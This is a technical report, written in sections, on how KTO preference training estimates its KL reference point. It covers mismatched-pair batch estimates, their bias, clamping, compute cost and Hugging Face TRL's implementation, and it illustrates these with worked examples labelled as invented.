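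Some ways of speeding up generation are safe to use when estimating the divergence. Iso and colleagues used speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the policy accepts or rejects them by a rule that preserves its output distribution. Generation fell from 134 to 87 seconds per step. Reusing outputs saves more time, but the reused outputs come from an earlier version of the policy. *REVO* (2026), a method for training a small model to imitate a larger one, uses each batch of outputs for ten updates, which reduces generation's share of training time from about 70% to 32%.

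Ethayarajh and colleagues' objection that sampling is too slow therefore holds for sampling at every step, especially since KTO's appeal is that it can learn from a fixed dataset. It is weaker against occasional sampling. Generating outputs at every fiftieth step would add about 5% to the training time, based on Iso and colleagues' timings. Developers could train with a faster estimate and use those outputs to check it.

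### Why reweighting old outputs fails

Importance weighting offers a way to use outputs from a different source. If an older policy π_old wrote the outputs, the divergence of the current policy is

KL(x) = average over π_old's outputs of w(y) · r(x,y), with w(y) = π_θ(y|x) / π_old(y|x)

The weight w corrects for how much more or less often the current policy would produce each output than the model that sampled it. In the three-output example, weights of 1.57, 0.58 and 0.21 change the reference model's average of −0.25 to the correct 0.19. Amini and colleagues give this formula for outputs sampled from a slightly outdated policy.

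The formula often can't be applied to approval data because it requires the probability that the original source gave to each output. Answers written by people have no such probability, and few datasets record it for answers from other models.

Even when the probabilities are known, the weights become useless as outputs get longer. The following calculation is a simplified one, worked out here. The logarithm of w is a sum over tokens. Suppose that each token contributes independently with a standard deviation of s, so that over T tokens log w is roughly normal with variance s²T. The weights must average 1, which fixes the mean of log w at −s²T/2, and the average squared weight is then

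E[w²] = exp(s²T)

This is roughly the number of old outputs that carry as much information as one fresh output.

| Output length, with s = 0.1 | Divergence between current and old policy | Typical weight | Old outputs per fresh one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.5 nats | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| 500 tokens | 2.5 nats | 0.08 | 150 |
| 1,000 tokens | 5 nats | 0.007 | 22,000 |

At 1,000 tokens, nearly all the weights are close to zero and the correct average depends on rare outputs with enormous weights. A batch of 32 will almost never contain one, so the estimate will usually be far too low. Dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't solve the problem, because one or two outputs then dominate the result. Capping the weights reduces the variance but introduces bias. Liu and colleagues mention such degenerate weights as a reason to avoid importance sampling with generative models.

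In this calculation, reweighting needs exp(2D) old outputs, where D is the divergence between the current and the old policy. It can therefore work for a few updates after the outputs were generated, while D is still a fraction of a nat, but not after many updates have made D large.

### Online training

Online training largely removes the objection that sampling takes too much compute, because the policy already generates its own training data as it learns. The KTO loss uses the log-ratios of these fresh outputs anyway, so averaging them adds almost no computation. Methods that generate a group of outputs for each prompt also provide a separate estimate per prompt.

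Liu and colleagues built an online version of KTO. In each round, the policy generates eight outputs for each of 1,024 prompts, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring output becomes a desirable example and the lowest-scoring an undesirable one, unless their scores are almost equal. After 32 training steps, the updated policy becomes both the starting point for the next round and the new reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, the online version had a length-adjusted win rate of 22.5%, against 17.4% for KTO trained on a fixed dataset.

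Liu and colleagues kept the estimate of z0 from mismatched pairs, so that gain is not evidence about sampling z0 from the policy. Averaging the log-ratios of their training examples would have given a biased estimate, because they generated the outputs at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95 and then selected the best and worst. In the three-output example, the selection alone changes the average log-ratio from 0.19 to −0.22 when the best and worst of eight ordinary draws are kept and ties are discarded. An unbiased estimate would need all eight outputs, drawn at a temperature of 1 without truncation, and new outputs as the policy changes.

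Replacing the reference model every 32 steps makes this less urgent, because the true z0 returns to zero each time and has little time to grow. When every prompt has several scored outputs, a developer can also use a method such as DPO, which compares outputs directly and needs no estimate of z0.

### Policies with two outcomes

When the policy can give only two answers, z0 has an exact formula, so sampling is unnecessary. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* describes a suitable model, a judge that answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a response is good. A single forward pass gives its probability of "yes". The paper does not apply KTO to the judge, and the derivation here does not rely on the paper.

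Let the policy give the desirable answer a probability of p, and the reference model a probability of q. Then

r = log(p/q)

z0 = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

r − z0 = (1 − p) · [ log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)) ]

If q is 0.5, the last logarithm is zero and the result is (1 − p) · log(p/(1 − p)), the formula used for the earlier table of two-outcome values. For any other q, the last logarithm is not zero and must be included. For example, if the reference model gives the right answer 90% of the time and the policy does so 95% of the time, r − z0 is 0.04, but the shorter formula would give 0.15.

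A language model also gives some probability to tokens other than "yes" and "no", so the two probabilities need rescaling to sum to one. Summing over every answer also works for any short list, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. It stops working if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the reasoning is part of the output and there are too many possible outputs to sum over.

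In the simplest case, using an exact value of z0 makes little difference to training. With q = 0.5, z0 cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.1, setting z0 to zero would change σ' by less than 0.007, which is under 3% of its peak.

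## How the estimate is made from mismatched pairs in a batch

Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt with the output of a different example in the batch and average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. This requires only scoring, which is fast enough to repeat at every training step.

### The shift and the average

Take a microbatch of m examples, (x_1, y_1) to (x_m, y_m).

1. Shift the outputs by one place, so that x_1 meets y_2, x_2 meets y_3, and so on. The last prompt, x_m, meets y_1.
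2. Score each mismatched pair under both models and subtract to get its log-ratio.
3. Average the m log-ratios.
4. If the average is negative, replace it by zero, because a KL divergence cannot be negative. This is clamping.
5. Use the result as the reference point for every example in the microbatch.

As a formula, with y_(m+1) standing for y_1:

ẑ0 = max( 0, (1/m) · Σ_i r(x_i, y_(i+1)) )

The following microbatch of four uses invented log-ratios.

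| Example | Label | Own log-ratio | Mismatched pair | Mismatched log-ratio | Own log-ratio − ẑ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desirable | +6 | (x_1, y_2) | +3.0 | +5 |
| 2 | Undesirable | −4 | (x_2, y_3) | −1.5 | −5 |
| 3 | Desirable | +2 | (x_3, y_4) | +2.0 | +1 |
| 4 | Undesirable | +1 | (x_4, y_1) | +0.5 | 0 |

The mismatched log-ratios add up to 4, so ẑ0 is 1. This calculation doesn't use the labels. The loss uses them afterwards to raise the probabilities of examples 1 and 3 and lower those of examples 2 and 4. With β = 0.1 and both λs at 1, the average loss is 0.43.

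If the last mismatched log-ratio were −6.5 instead of +0.5, the average would be −0.75, so ẑ0 would be clamped to zero. The clamp applies to the average, not to each pair. Clamping each log-ratio before averaging would raise the estimate in the table from 1 to 1.375.

A shift avoids returning any output to its own prompt, which a random reshuffle often does. With four outputs, 15 of the 24 possible orders do so at least once. Scoring every mismatched pair would also work, but four examples have 12 such pairs, three times as many as the shift uses. The drawback of using only m pairs is that the estimate depends on the order of the examples. Four examples can be arranged in a circle in six ways, and each gives a different set of pairs.

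The microbatch must contain at least two examples. With only one, x_1 is paired with its own y_1. If that example's log-ratio is positive, the estimate equals it, and the distance from the reference point is zero however far the policy has moved.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried KTO without a reference model, to save memory. They treat the reference model as if it gave every output the same probability, and estimate the new reference point as

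max( 0, (1/m) · Σ log π_θ(y_j|x_i) )

over mismatched pairs. This expression is always zero, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. If their software followed the printed formula, the variant had no working reference point at all. It scored 47.5% on GSM8K, against 53.5% for standard KTO, but the missing reference model could explain the difference on its own.

### What the extra scoring costs

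By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass, which computes probabilities, takes one unit of work, and a backward pass, which computes gradients, takes two. Without the estimate, a KTO step takes four units, one for each forward pass through the policy and the reference model and two for the backward pass through the policy. The estimate adds a forward pass through each model, but no backward pass because of the stop-gradient.

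The reference model never changes, so software can compute its scores for all the pairs once before training and cache them. The policy's scores change with every update, so the software must recompute them for the mismatched pairs each time.

| Setting | Without the estimate | With the estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model scores at every step | 4 | 6 | 50% |
| Cached reference scores | 3 | 4 | 33% |

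Many training runs also use gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. The recomputation adds roughly one unit to every figure in the table, so the estimate increases compute by 40% without caching and by 25% with it. Hugging Face turns checkpointing on by default in TRL, its open-source training library.

Caching saves less than the table suggests because both kinds of pair must still be scored under the reference model before training starts, which takes two units per example. A single pass then takes 2 + 4 = 6 units per example, the same as without caching, so the only benefit is that the reference model does not have to stay in memory during training. Over three passes, TRL's default, caching reduces the total from 18 units per example to 14, a saving of 22%.

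Computing the estimate involves about as many tokens as the ordinary scoring, since it uses the same prompts and outputs, paired differently. This count excludes padding, the filler that brings sequences in a batch to equal length. Padding can make the mismatched pass slower if the longest output is paired with the longest prompt.

The estimate increases computation by 50%, which is small compared with the increase from sampling, which made a training step 3.6 times as long in Iso and colleagues' measurements. But KTO with the estimate still needs more computation than DPO on the same comparisons. It needs 12 units per pair of outputs, while DPO needs eight, or four per output.

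### The implementation in TRL

Hugging Face's TRL library still includes a command for KTO, and mismatched pairs remain its standard way of estimating the KL reference point. The current documentation describes pairing each prompt with a completion from elsewhere in the batch.

Before training starts, Hugging Face's 2025 code for its KTO trainer divides the dataset into consecutive groups, each the size of one device's microbatch. Within each group it moves the last output to the front, then attaches the resulting mismatched pair to each example as additional columns. This pairs x_2 with y_1 and x_1 with y_m, which is the reverse of the shift in the KTO paper. A user's own version, posted on Hugging Face's forum in *Verify the correctness of implementation of KTO*, shifts in the paper's direction. When the examples are in random order, the direction makes no difference on average.

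At each step, the policy scores the mismatched pairs with gradient tracking switched off. The reference model scores them too, unless its results are already cached. Each device averages its own log-ratios. The software then averages these values across devices and clamps the result below at zero, so all devices share one reference point, ẑ0. If four devices have averages of 2, −5, 1 and 4, ẑ0 is 0.5. Clamping each device's average first would give 1.75.

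This pooling applies the formula jointly to all the microbatches that the devices process at the same time. With eight devices and eight examples on each, ẑ0 is an average over 64 pairs. The pooling does not include successive microbatches in gradient accumulation, where each device processes several before the optimiser updates the policy. Four rounds of accumulation produce four separate reference points within one update, each from 64 pairs. Hugging Face therefore gives separate advice on the batch size per step and the total batch size.

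#### The same outputs for rewards and estimate

In a comment in the code, Hugging Face's developers recommend estimating the reference point from the same set of outputs that the batch uses for its rewards, only with different prompts. They give no reason, but a short derivation suggests one. Write any log-ratio as

r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)

where a depends only on the prompt, b only on the output, and c is whatever remains. The shifted pairs contain every prompt once and every output once, so the averages of a and b are the same as in the matched pairs. If the clamp is inactive, subtracting the estimate from the batch's average log-ratio leaves

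average of c(x_i, y_i) − average of c(x_i, y_(i+1))

Because the mismatched pairs use the batch's own outputs, subtracting ẑ0 from the average log-ratio leaves only the effect of pairing each output with the right prompt. Suppose training has added 10 nats to the log-ratio of one long output, whatever prompt comes before it. In a microbatch of four on one device, this raises both the average log-ratio and ẑ0 by 2.5 nats, so the difference between them doesn't change. If the estimate used outputs from another batch, the average would rise by 2.5 nats relative to the reference point. The increase cancels only in the average. Relative to the reference point, the long output still rises by 7.5 nats and the other three fall by 2.5 nats.

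#### Why the order must stay fixed

This arrangement is also why TRL must read the data in sequential order. TRL prepares the mismatched pairs in advance and stores each one with its example. If it shuffled the examples afterwards, the pairs would still be mismatched and any cached scores would still be correct, but most of the mismatched outputs would belong to examples in other batches, so the estimate would lose the cancellation just described.

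When the data is read sequentially, every pass repeats the same batches and the same mismatched pairs, so a prompt paired with an unusual output is paired with it again each time. The order of the dataset also determines which examples share a batch. If the file lists all the desirable outputs first, most batches contain only one label.

Length limits can also undermine the cancellation. TRL cuts sequences after 1,024 tokens by default. Suppose one example has a 900-token prompt and a 100-token output, and its neighbour has a 100-token prompt and an 800-token output, so both fit within the limit. If the limit also applies to mismatched pairs, as it did in the 2025 code, the long prompt leaves room for only 124 tokens of the long output. The estimate is then based on 224 output tokens, while the rewards are based on 900. Because log-ratios are sums over tokens, the estimate will usually be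 closer to zero than without the cut.

#### What the "kl" metric records

TRL logs the reference point as "kl". In the 2025 code, this is ẑ0 after clamping, averaged over the steps since the last log entry. A long run of zeros could mean that the average before clamping is slightly negative or that it is −50. If that average alternates between +2 and −2, the logged value is 1. Seeing how often the clamp is active requires recording the average before clamping.

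### When neighbouring examples share a prompt

The shift produces mismatched pairs only if neighbouring examples have different prompts. Preference data often do not meet this condition. Ethayarajh and colleagues convert n comparisons into 2n separate examples for most of their experiments, and TRL makes the same conversion automatically when a user supplies comparisons. Hugging Face's KTO example uses the kto-mix-14k dataset, which the model-training platform Oumi describes as a reformatted version of the comparison dataset dpo-mix-7k. After such a conversion, each prompt occurs at least twice.

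The order in which the conversion writes the copies determines whether they are neighbours. They are neighbours in a small sample dataset in Clay (2024), *KTOTrainer(Kahneman-Tversky Optimization Trainer)筆記*, a blog post about using TRL. Its first seven rows contain one question twice in succession and another three times. If those rows formed one microbatch, three of the seven supposedly mismatched pairs would match a prompt with an answer to that same prompt.

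When the data are comparisons, the direction of the shift determines which outputs are still paired with their own prompts. Suppose a microbatch contains two comparisons, A and B, with the preferred output before the rejected one in each.

| Prompt | Own output | Output it meets in the KTO paper's shift | Output it meets in TRL's 2025 shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Preferred A | **Rejected A** | Rejected B |
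| A | Rejected A | Preferred B | **Preferred A** |
| B | Preferred B | **Rejected B** | Rejected A |
| B | Rejected B | Preferred A | **Preferred B** |

The pairs in bold are matched. With the paper's shift, they all contain rejected outputs, whose log-ratios training pushes down, so the estimate is too low. With TRL's shift, they all contain preferred outputs, and the estimate is too high. Suppose the preferred outputs have log-ratios of +10 with their own prompts, the rejected ones have −10, and every truly mismatched pair has +1. The estimate should then be 1, but the paper's shift gives an average of −4.5, which the clamp turns into zero, and TRL's shift gives 5.5. At β = 0.1, TRL's error of 4.5 nats can change σ' by up to 0.043, or 17% of its peak.

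The extreme case is a microbatch of two containing a single comparison, because neither pair is mismatched. On one device, ẑ0 is then the average of the two outputs' own log-ratios, provided that this is not negative. The preferred output lies half the difference between them above the reference point, and the rejected output lies half the difference below it. KTO then compares the two outputs with each other, much as DPO does, and the reference point contains no separate information about the policy's divergence.

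The simplest remedy is to shuffle the examples once, after splitting the comparisons but before preparing the mismatched pairs. In a dataset of 14,000 examples where every prompt occurs twice, the chance that a given example's neighbour shares its prompt is about 1 in 14,000, so the dataset will contain about one such pair on average. Shuffling the comparisons before splitting them does not help if the split leaves the two halves of each one next to each other. Listing all the preferred outputs before all the rejected ones separates the halves, but it produces batches with a single label, so the estimate would come entirely from preferred outputs in one part of training and entirely from rejected outputs in the other.

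Keeping only one output per prompt removes the problem but leaves less data. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried this on UltraFeedback to show that KTO does not need both outputs from each comparison. GSM8K accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50.0% and BIG-Bench Hard accuracy from 52.6% to 49.9%. The smaller dataset is enough to explain the drop, so the result does not measure how shared prompts affect the estimate.

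Approval data from chat logs can have a milder form of the same problem. If a log lists the turns of a conversation in order, neighbouring examples share most of their text even though no two prompts are identical, so an answer from the next turn may fit the current prompt quite well. Shuffling the examples reduces this risk too.

### How the KTO paper's account of the estimate changed

The first version of the KTO paper, from February 2024, defined the reference point as β times the KL divergence, averaged over all prompts in the dataset. Later versions define z0 as the divergence for the example's own prompt and move β outside z0. In a footnote, Ethayarajh and colleagues explain they moved the use of several prompts out of the loss definition for clarity.

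The change is substantive because the two definitions describe different quantities. The first is closer to the software, in which all examples in a microbatch share one value averaged over several prompts. The later definition gives each prompt its own z0, which the theory requires to cancel that prompt's normaliser. But the procedure never computes a separate value for each prompt, so training does not gain this theoretical advantage.

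In an intermediate version of the paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the estimate by appealing to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind most easily. A rater would give too much weight to recently assessed outputs, even if they had nothing to do with the current prompt. On this view, the estimate's bias is desirable because it brings the estimate closer to the reference point a person would use.

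The argument is a weak justification for this procedure. A training batch may combine examples from many raters, in an order unrelated to what any of them saw recently. Using larger batches or pooling across devices also changes the estimate without changing any rater's memory. And the log-ratio measures how far training has moved the policy, which raters cannot perceive.

The same version also contains a notation error. Its formula sums over all i ≠ j and divides by m. Taken literally, for a microbatch of four, this adds 12 log-ratios and divides by 4, giving three times the average. The surrounding text refers to m pairs, so the sum must cover only those. The current version removes the ambiguity by specifying the shift, and describes the result as a biased surrogate for z0. Clamping causes part of that bias, but the unclamped average would also be biased because the outputs are not sampled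 from the policy.

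## The bias from scoring outputs the policy did not write

The bias of the unclamped batch estimate follows from an identity that holds for outputs from any source. Published work gives the identity's two extreme cases, and this report derives the general form in one line of algebra.

### What an average log-ratio measures

Let μ(y|x) be the probability that some source, such as a human writer or another model, answers prompt x with output y. Adding and subtracting log μ(y|x) splits the log-ratio in two:

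r(x,y) = [log μ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] − [log μ(y|x) − log π_θ(y|x)]

Write KL(p‖q) for the average of log(p/q) over outputs drawn from p, so that z0 is KL(π_θ‖π_ref). Averaging over the source's outputs turns each bracket into a KL divergence:

average of r(x,y) over μ = KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π_θ)

The average log-ratio is therefore how many nats closer training has brought the policy to the source. When the source is human writers, the probabilities of their answers are unknown, so neither divergence can be computed. The difference between the two can still be computed because log μ cancels.

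If the source is the policy itself, KL(μ‖π_θ) is zero and the average is z0. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls this case the K1 estimator.

If the source is the reference model, the other divergence is zero and the average is −KL(π_ref‖π_θ), which is never positive. In the earlier example with three possible outputs, the average is −0.25, while z0 is 0.19. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes the average with its sign reversed as an unbiased estimate of KL(π_ref‖π_θ). When the two models are close, this estimate is a reasonable substitute for z0 (0.25 against 0.19 in the example). It works only if the reference model generated each output for the prompt it is scored with, so it doesn't work for mismatched pairs.

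The average log-ratio can be exactly zero when the outputs come from a source other than the policy, such as a mixture of the policy and the reference model in the right proportion. Ethayarajh and colleagues use such a mixture in proving that PPO-Clip, a reinforcement learning loss, belongs to the same family as DPO. In the three-output example, the mixture is 57% policy and 43% reference model. An average of zero is therefore no evidence that the policy has stayed close to the reference model.

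The training curves in *From r to Q* (2024) fit the identity. The paper used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. When the reference model had already been fine-tuned on such summaries, the average log-ratios of both preferred and rejected summaries fell during training. Without that fine-tuning, the averages showed little trend, and the average for preferred summaries stayed above zero.

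Liu and colleagues expect good outputs to have lower log-ratios if they come from a model worse than the policy, and higher ones if they come from a better model. The identity shows that the more exact condition is whether training has moved the policy towards the source model. This may not hold for a better model that writes very differently from the policy.

### The bias for mismatched pairs

In a large shuffled dataset, the output that the shift pairs with a prompt is close to a random draw from all the outputs in the dataset. Call this distribution μ_D. It does not depend on the prompt, although both models' probabilities do. Before clamping, the expected estimate is

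E[ẑ0] = average over prompts of [ KL(μ_D‖π_ref) − KL(μ_D‖π_θ) ]

Subtracting the average of z0 over the same prompts gives the bias:

bias = average over prompts of [ KL(μ_D‖π_ref) − KL(μ_D‖π_θ) − KL(π_θ‖π_ref) ]

The estimate is too high when the first divergence exceeds the sum of the other two. This happens roughly when the policy is partway from the reference model to the dataset's outputs. The estimate is too low whenever the policy has moved away from those outputs, and often when it has moved only slightly towards them but changed a lot in other ways.

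The batch estimate uses no importance weights to correct for the source, and weights for outputs as unlikely as these would be useless anyway.

#### A two-prompt example

Suppose a dataset has two prompts, x1 with output a and x2 with output b. The models can also write a third output, c, which is not in the data. The table gives the probabilities for x1, and the probabilities for x2 are the same with a and b swapped. Both prompts therefore have the same true divergence and the same mismatched log-ratio.

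| Model | a | b | c | True KL divergence | Mismatched average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.194 | −0.693 |
| Policy B | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.339 | +0.693 |

The shift pairs x1 with b, so the mismatched average depends only on how training changed the probability of b. Policy A halved that probability, which gives a log-ratio of −0.693, and Policy B doubled it, which gives 0.693. The estimate is therefore 0.89 nats too low for Policy A and 0.35 nats too high for Policy B. Clamping would raise Policy A's estimate to zero, which is still too low.

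Policy A has learned to distinguish the prompts, giving each prompt's own answer more probability and the other prompt's answer less. Policy B has learned to give both a and b more probability, whatever the prompt.

At β = 0.1, neither error is large enough to matter in training, but they can be much larger for real outputs with hundreds of tokens.

#### Probability that moves outside the data

The example also shows why a larger dataset may not help. Suppose c stands for many different outputs, and Policy A puts its 0.15 on a single one of them. If the reference model gave that output a probability of one in a million, the true divergence is 2.13 nats instead of 0.194. If the probability was 10^−20, the divergence is 6.96 nats. The mismatched average is −0.693 in every case, because it depends only on the probabilities of a and b.

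Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that a policy trained offline with a method such as DPO can have an infinite divergence from the reference model when the data cover only part of what the policy could write. Their method, HyPO, trains on a fixed set of comparisons but samples outputs from the policy to penalise the divergence. In their summarisation experiments, it had a higher win rate and a lower divergence than DPO.

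Averaging over more mismatched pairs therefore makes the estimate less noisy, but it can't show where the rest of the policy's probability has gone.

#### Why k3 does not help

The k3 estimator, exp(−r) − 1 + r, is never negative, so using it on mismatched pairs would make clamping unnecessary. The bias would remain, because k3 also needs outputs from the policy. According to the PyTorch documentation page *k3_kl_token_estimate*, k3 does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction when the tokens come from any other source.

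In the two-prompt example, k3 gives 0.307 for Policy A and 0.193 for Policy B, even though Policy B has the larger true divergence. Longer outputs make the error much worse. A single mismatched output with a log-ratio of −20 contributes about 485 million nats to the average, which would push z0 so high that every example in the batch would stop contributing to training. The plain average is safer, even though it can be negative.

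### Changes in style and changes in fit

Splitting each log-ratio into two parts makes it easier to see what the estimate does measure:

r(x,y) = b(y) + f(x,y)

Here b(y) is the output's average log-ratio over all prompts in the dataset, and f(x,y) is its log-ratio with prompt x minus that average. A change in style, format or length that applies to every prompt appears in b, while a change in how well the policy matches answers to prompts appears in f. Policy A changed mainly in f, which is 0.58 nats for a matched pair, compared with −0.11 for b. Policy B changed mainly in b, which is 0.55 nats, compared with −0.14 for f.

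Mismatched pairs combine prompts and outputs at random, so in a large dataset f averages to zero over them. It does not average to zero over the policy's own outputs, because the policy wrote each one for its prompt. Hence

E[ẑ0] = average of b over the dataset's outputs

average z0 = average of b over the policy's outputs + average of f over the policy's outputs

The bias is the difference between these lines. If the policy's outputs have an average fit of 5 nats, the estimate leaves out all 5. The estimate is also biased if the dataset's outputs differ in style from the policy's.

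The output part of the bias is especially important for long outputs, because a language model predicts each token from the prompt and all the preceding tokens. After three sentences of a recipe, both the policy and the reference model will give high probability to more of the recipe, even if the prompt was about tax law. The wrong prompt should therefore mainly affect the early tokens, while later tokens should have similar log-ratios with either the right or the wrong prompt. If so, ẑ0 mostly measures how training has changed the way the policy continues text that resembles the dataset.

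#### Style is tracked only if the dataset matches the policy

In the earlier bullet-list example, the reference model uses lists in 10% of its answers, and training changes only that share. If the change is the same for every prompt, the fit does not change, so this should be the easiest case for the estimate. The table compares the true divergence with the expected mismatched average for three datasets.

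| Policy's share of lists | True KL divergence | Average if 10% of the data are lists | Average if 50% are | Average if 90% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | −0.37 | 0.51 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 1.76 | −1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |

The estimate is correct only when lists are as common in the dataset as in the policy's answers. With 10% lists, the dataset resembles the reference model's outputs and the average log-ratio is negative. With 90% lists, the estimate is too high until the policy learns to use lists as often as the dataset does, and then it is correct.

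The dataset with 50% lists is the most relevant to KTO, which trains on desirable and undesirable outputs together. If most desirable outputs contain lists and most undesirable ones don't, the policy learns to write like the desirable half, but the estimate still averages over both halves. As the policy's share of lists rises from 50% to 90%, the true divergence more than triples and the estimate falls to zero.

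Ethayarajh and colleagues warn of a similar effect, in which ẑ0 may be an underestimate because the policy may learn to give undesirable outputs less probability after any prompt, not just their own. In the table, this is the drop in the log-ratio of every answer without a list. They discuss the effect for models already fine-tuned on the same data, but it does not require earlier fine-tuning.

#### Which sign is more likely?

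Their warning concerns the output part. The missing fit is another reason to expect an underestimate, which the earlier formula for an exact reference point makes clearer. If the policy is optimal for a reward r*, with average reward m(x) on its own outputs, then r(x,y) − z0 = [r*(x,y) − m(x)] / β. Averaging both sides over the dataset's outputs gives

bias on prompt x = [ average reward of the dataset's outputs as answers to x − m(x) ] / β

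Most outputs written for other prompts are poor answers to the current prompt, so the bias should be negative. If those outputs have an average reward of 0 and the policy's own answers have an average of 1, the estimate is 10 nats too low at β = 0.1.

Actual training may not produce such a large gap, because KTO never trains on the mismatched pairs. Their log-ratios depend on how the policy generalises from the matched pairs, and training does not directly make irrelevant answers less likely. A policy that starts from a model trained on little chat data could learn to make anything resembling a chat answer more likely after any prompt, as Policy B did. An underestimate is therefore more likely once the policy answers its prompts well, but an overestimate is quite possible earlier in training.

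### The best case for this reference point

This is bias only if the goal is to estimate the KL divergence. The family of losses that Ethayarajh and colleagues define allows the reference outputs to come from any distribution. If they come from the dataset instead of the policy, the mismatched average before clamping is an unbiased estimate of the new reference point, averaged over prompts. On this view, the software correctly implements a different loss from the one in the paper, except that it clamps the average and uses a single value for every prompt. The paper's KTO results support that loss more directly than they support one with an exact z0, because training used the estimate.

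There is also a reason to prefer the biased estimate. KTO's reference point is meant to rise when the policy increases rewards bluntly and stay flat when the policy learns what makes a particular answer good. The true divergence rises in both cases, since any change in the policy's distribution adds to it. A reference point that measured only changes common to all prompts would be closer to what was intended.

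Suppose training adds 15 nats to the log-ratio of every output in the dataset, whatever the prompt, because the outputs share a format that the reference model rarely used. On their own prompts, desirable outputs gain another 5 nats and undesirable ones lose 5, so their log-ratios are 20 and 10. The average log-ratio over mismatched prompt-output pairs is 15. If the policy now writes answers like the desirable ones, the true divergence is about 20.

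| Reference point | σ' for desirable outputs | σ' for undesirable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched average, 15 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| True KL divergence, 20 | 0.250 | 0.197 |
| Zero | 0.105 | 0.197 |

The mismatched average removes the shared 15 nats and gives both labels the same weight. The true divergence also removes most of the imbalance, so the mismatched average is only slightly better than an exact z0, though much better than setting z0 to zero.

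The weakness of this argument is that the shared format in the example occurs equally in good and bad outputs. A policy that increases its rewards bluntly would more likely exploit a feature that occurs mainly in good ones, such as the bullet lists above. The desirable outputs' gains and the undesirable outputs' losses would then cancel in the mismatched average, and the estimate can stay near zero while the policy fills its answers with lists. The estimate does respond to changes that both halves of the data share, but the opposing labels already discourage those changes.

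The policy's probabilities for irrelevant answers may also be unreliable. In experiments with an offline version of PPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues found it important to compute the KL penalty from the tokens that occurred in the outputs, not from the whole vocabulary. They suspect that the rest of the distribution is poorly calibrated. The same problem may affect the log-ratio of an answer the policy would almost never write, such as one about recipes after a question about tax law.

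### Does human bias justify the estimate's bias?

Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the estimate by appealing to the availability heuristic, which makes it plausible that a human reference point would be biased too. But a realistic model of people could be biased differently from the estimate, even in the opposite direction.

The heuristic gives recent outputs extra weight, but this small human bias does not justify giving them all the weight, as the batch estimate does. If a rater gave 80% of the weight to what the policy writes and 20% to the mismatched output, the reference point in the two-prompt example would be 0.017 for Policy A and 0.410 for Policy B. The batch estimate before clamping is −0.693 for Policy A and +0.693 for Policy B.

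People also probably remember outputs together with the prompts they answered. Someone who has just approved an excellent recipe may expect more of the next answer, even if it is about tax law. They are unlikely to compare that answer with the recipe as a response to the tax question, which is the comparison implied by a mismatched pair. If memories of recent quality shift the human reference point, the recipe's log-ratio with its own prompt would represent that shift better than its log-ratio with the tax question. The two can have opposite signs, as with Policy A, where the matched log-ratio is +0.47 and the mismatched one is −0.69.

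Later work by Liu and colleagues, including Ethayarajh, weakens the defence further. They argue that people's perception of what a model can produce loosely follows samples from the current policy, with too much weight on extreme outcomes, and that data from other sources can deviate sharply from that perception. If this is correct, sampled outputs would be closer to a human reference point than the dataset's outputs. The evidence is limited because they assume that probability distortions found in experiments with money also apply to text. They cite efficiency as the reason for keeping mismatched pairs.

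### Comparing the estimate with sampled outputs

The typical size of the bias in a real training run, and even its sign, are unknown. The arguments above do not establish them, and Ethayarajh and colleagues do not report a comparison between ẑ0 and a divergence estimated from the policy's own outputs. A limited literature search found no such comparison elsewhere.

The comparison would not be expensive. At intervals during training, a developer could have the policy write one output for each of a few hundred prompts, sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation, and calculate three averages:

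| Average log-ratio | Outputs | Prompts | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | From the dataset | Mismatched | 1 |
| S | From the policy | Mismatched | 4 |
| P | From the policy | Their own | 9 |

D is the batch estimate before clamping and P is the sampled estimate of z0, so D − P estimates the bias. Subtracting the average S from each separates the bias into two causes. D − S is the difference in style between the dataset's outputs and the policy's, and P − S is how much better the policy's outputs fit their own prompts, which can't be measured from mismatched pairs. In the invented result, the batch estimate is 8 nats too low, 3 from style and 5 from fit.

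If most of the bias came from style, leaving undesirable outputs out of the estimate might reduce it, since the policy is learning to write like the desirable ones. If most of it came from fit, changing which outputs the estimate uses would not help as long as they were still paired with the wrong prompts.

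## Errors from clamping, small batches and one value for all prompts

The batch estimate would contain errors even if the mismatched pairs were a fair substitute for the policy's own outputs and there were no off-policy bias. This is because the software averages only a few pairs, replaces a negative average with zero, and applies the result to every prompt in the batch. The figures below come from applying the formula for ẑ0 to assumed log-ratios, not from training runs.

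### Clamping

Write A for the average of the m mismatched log-ratios before clamping, so that ẑ0 = max(0, A). This function is convex, since its graph is flat up to zero and then rises. Jensen's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that the average of a convex function is never below the function of the average:

E[max(0, A)] ≥ max(0, E[A]) ≥ E[A]

Clamping therefore raises the expected estimate whenever A can be negative. If A is equally likely to be 6 or −6, it averages 0, but the clamped value is 6 or 0 and averages 3.

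Clamping also lowers the variance, which is half the average squared gap between the averages of two independent batches. Clamping both averages can narrow that gap but never widen it. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 6 to 3. Ethayarajh and colleagues note both the upward bias and the lower variance.

If A follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the expected estimate is

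E[ẑ0] = μ · Φ(μ/s) + s · φ(μ/s)

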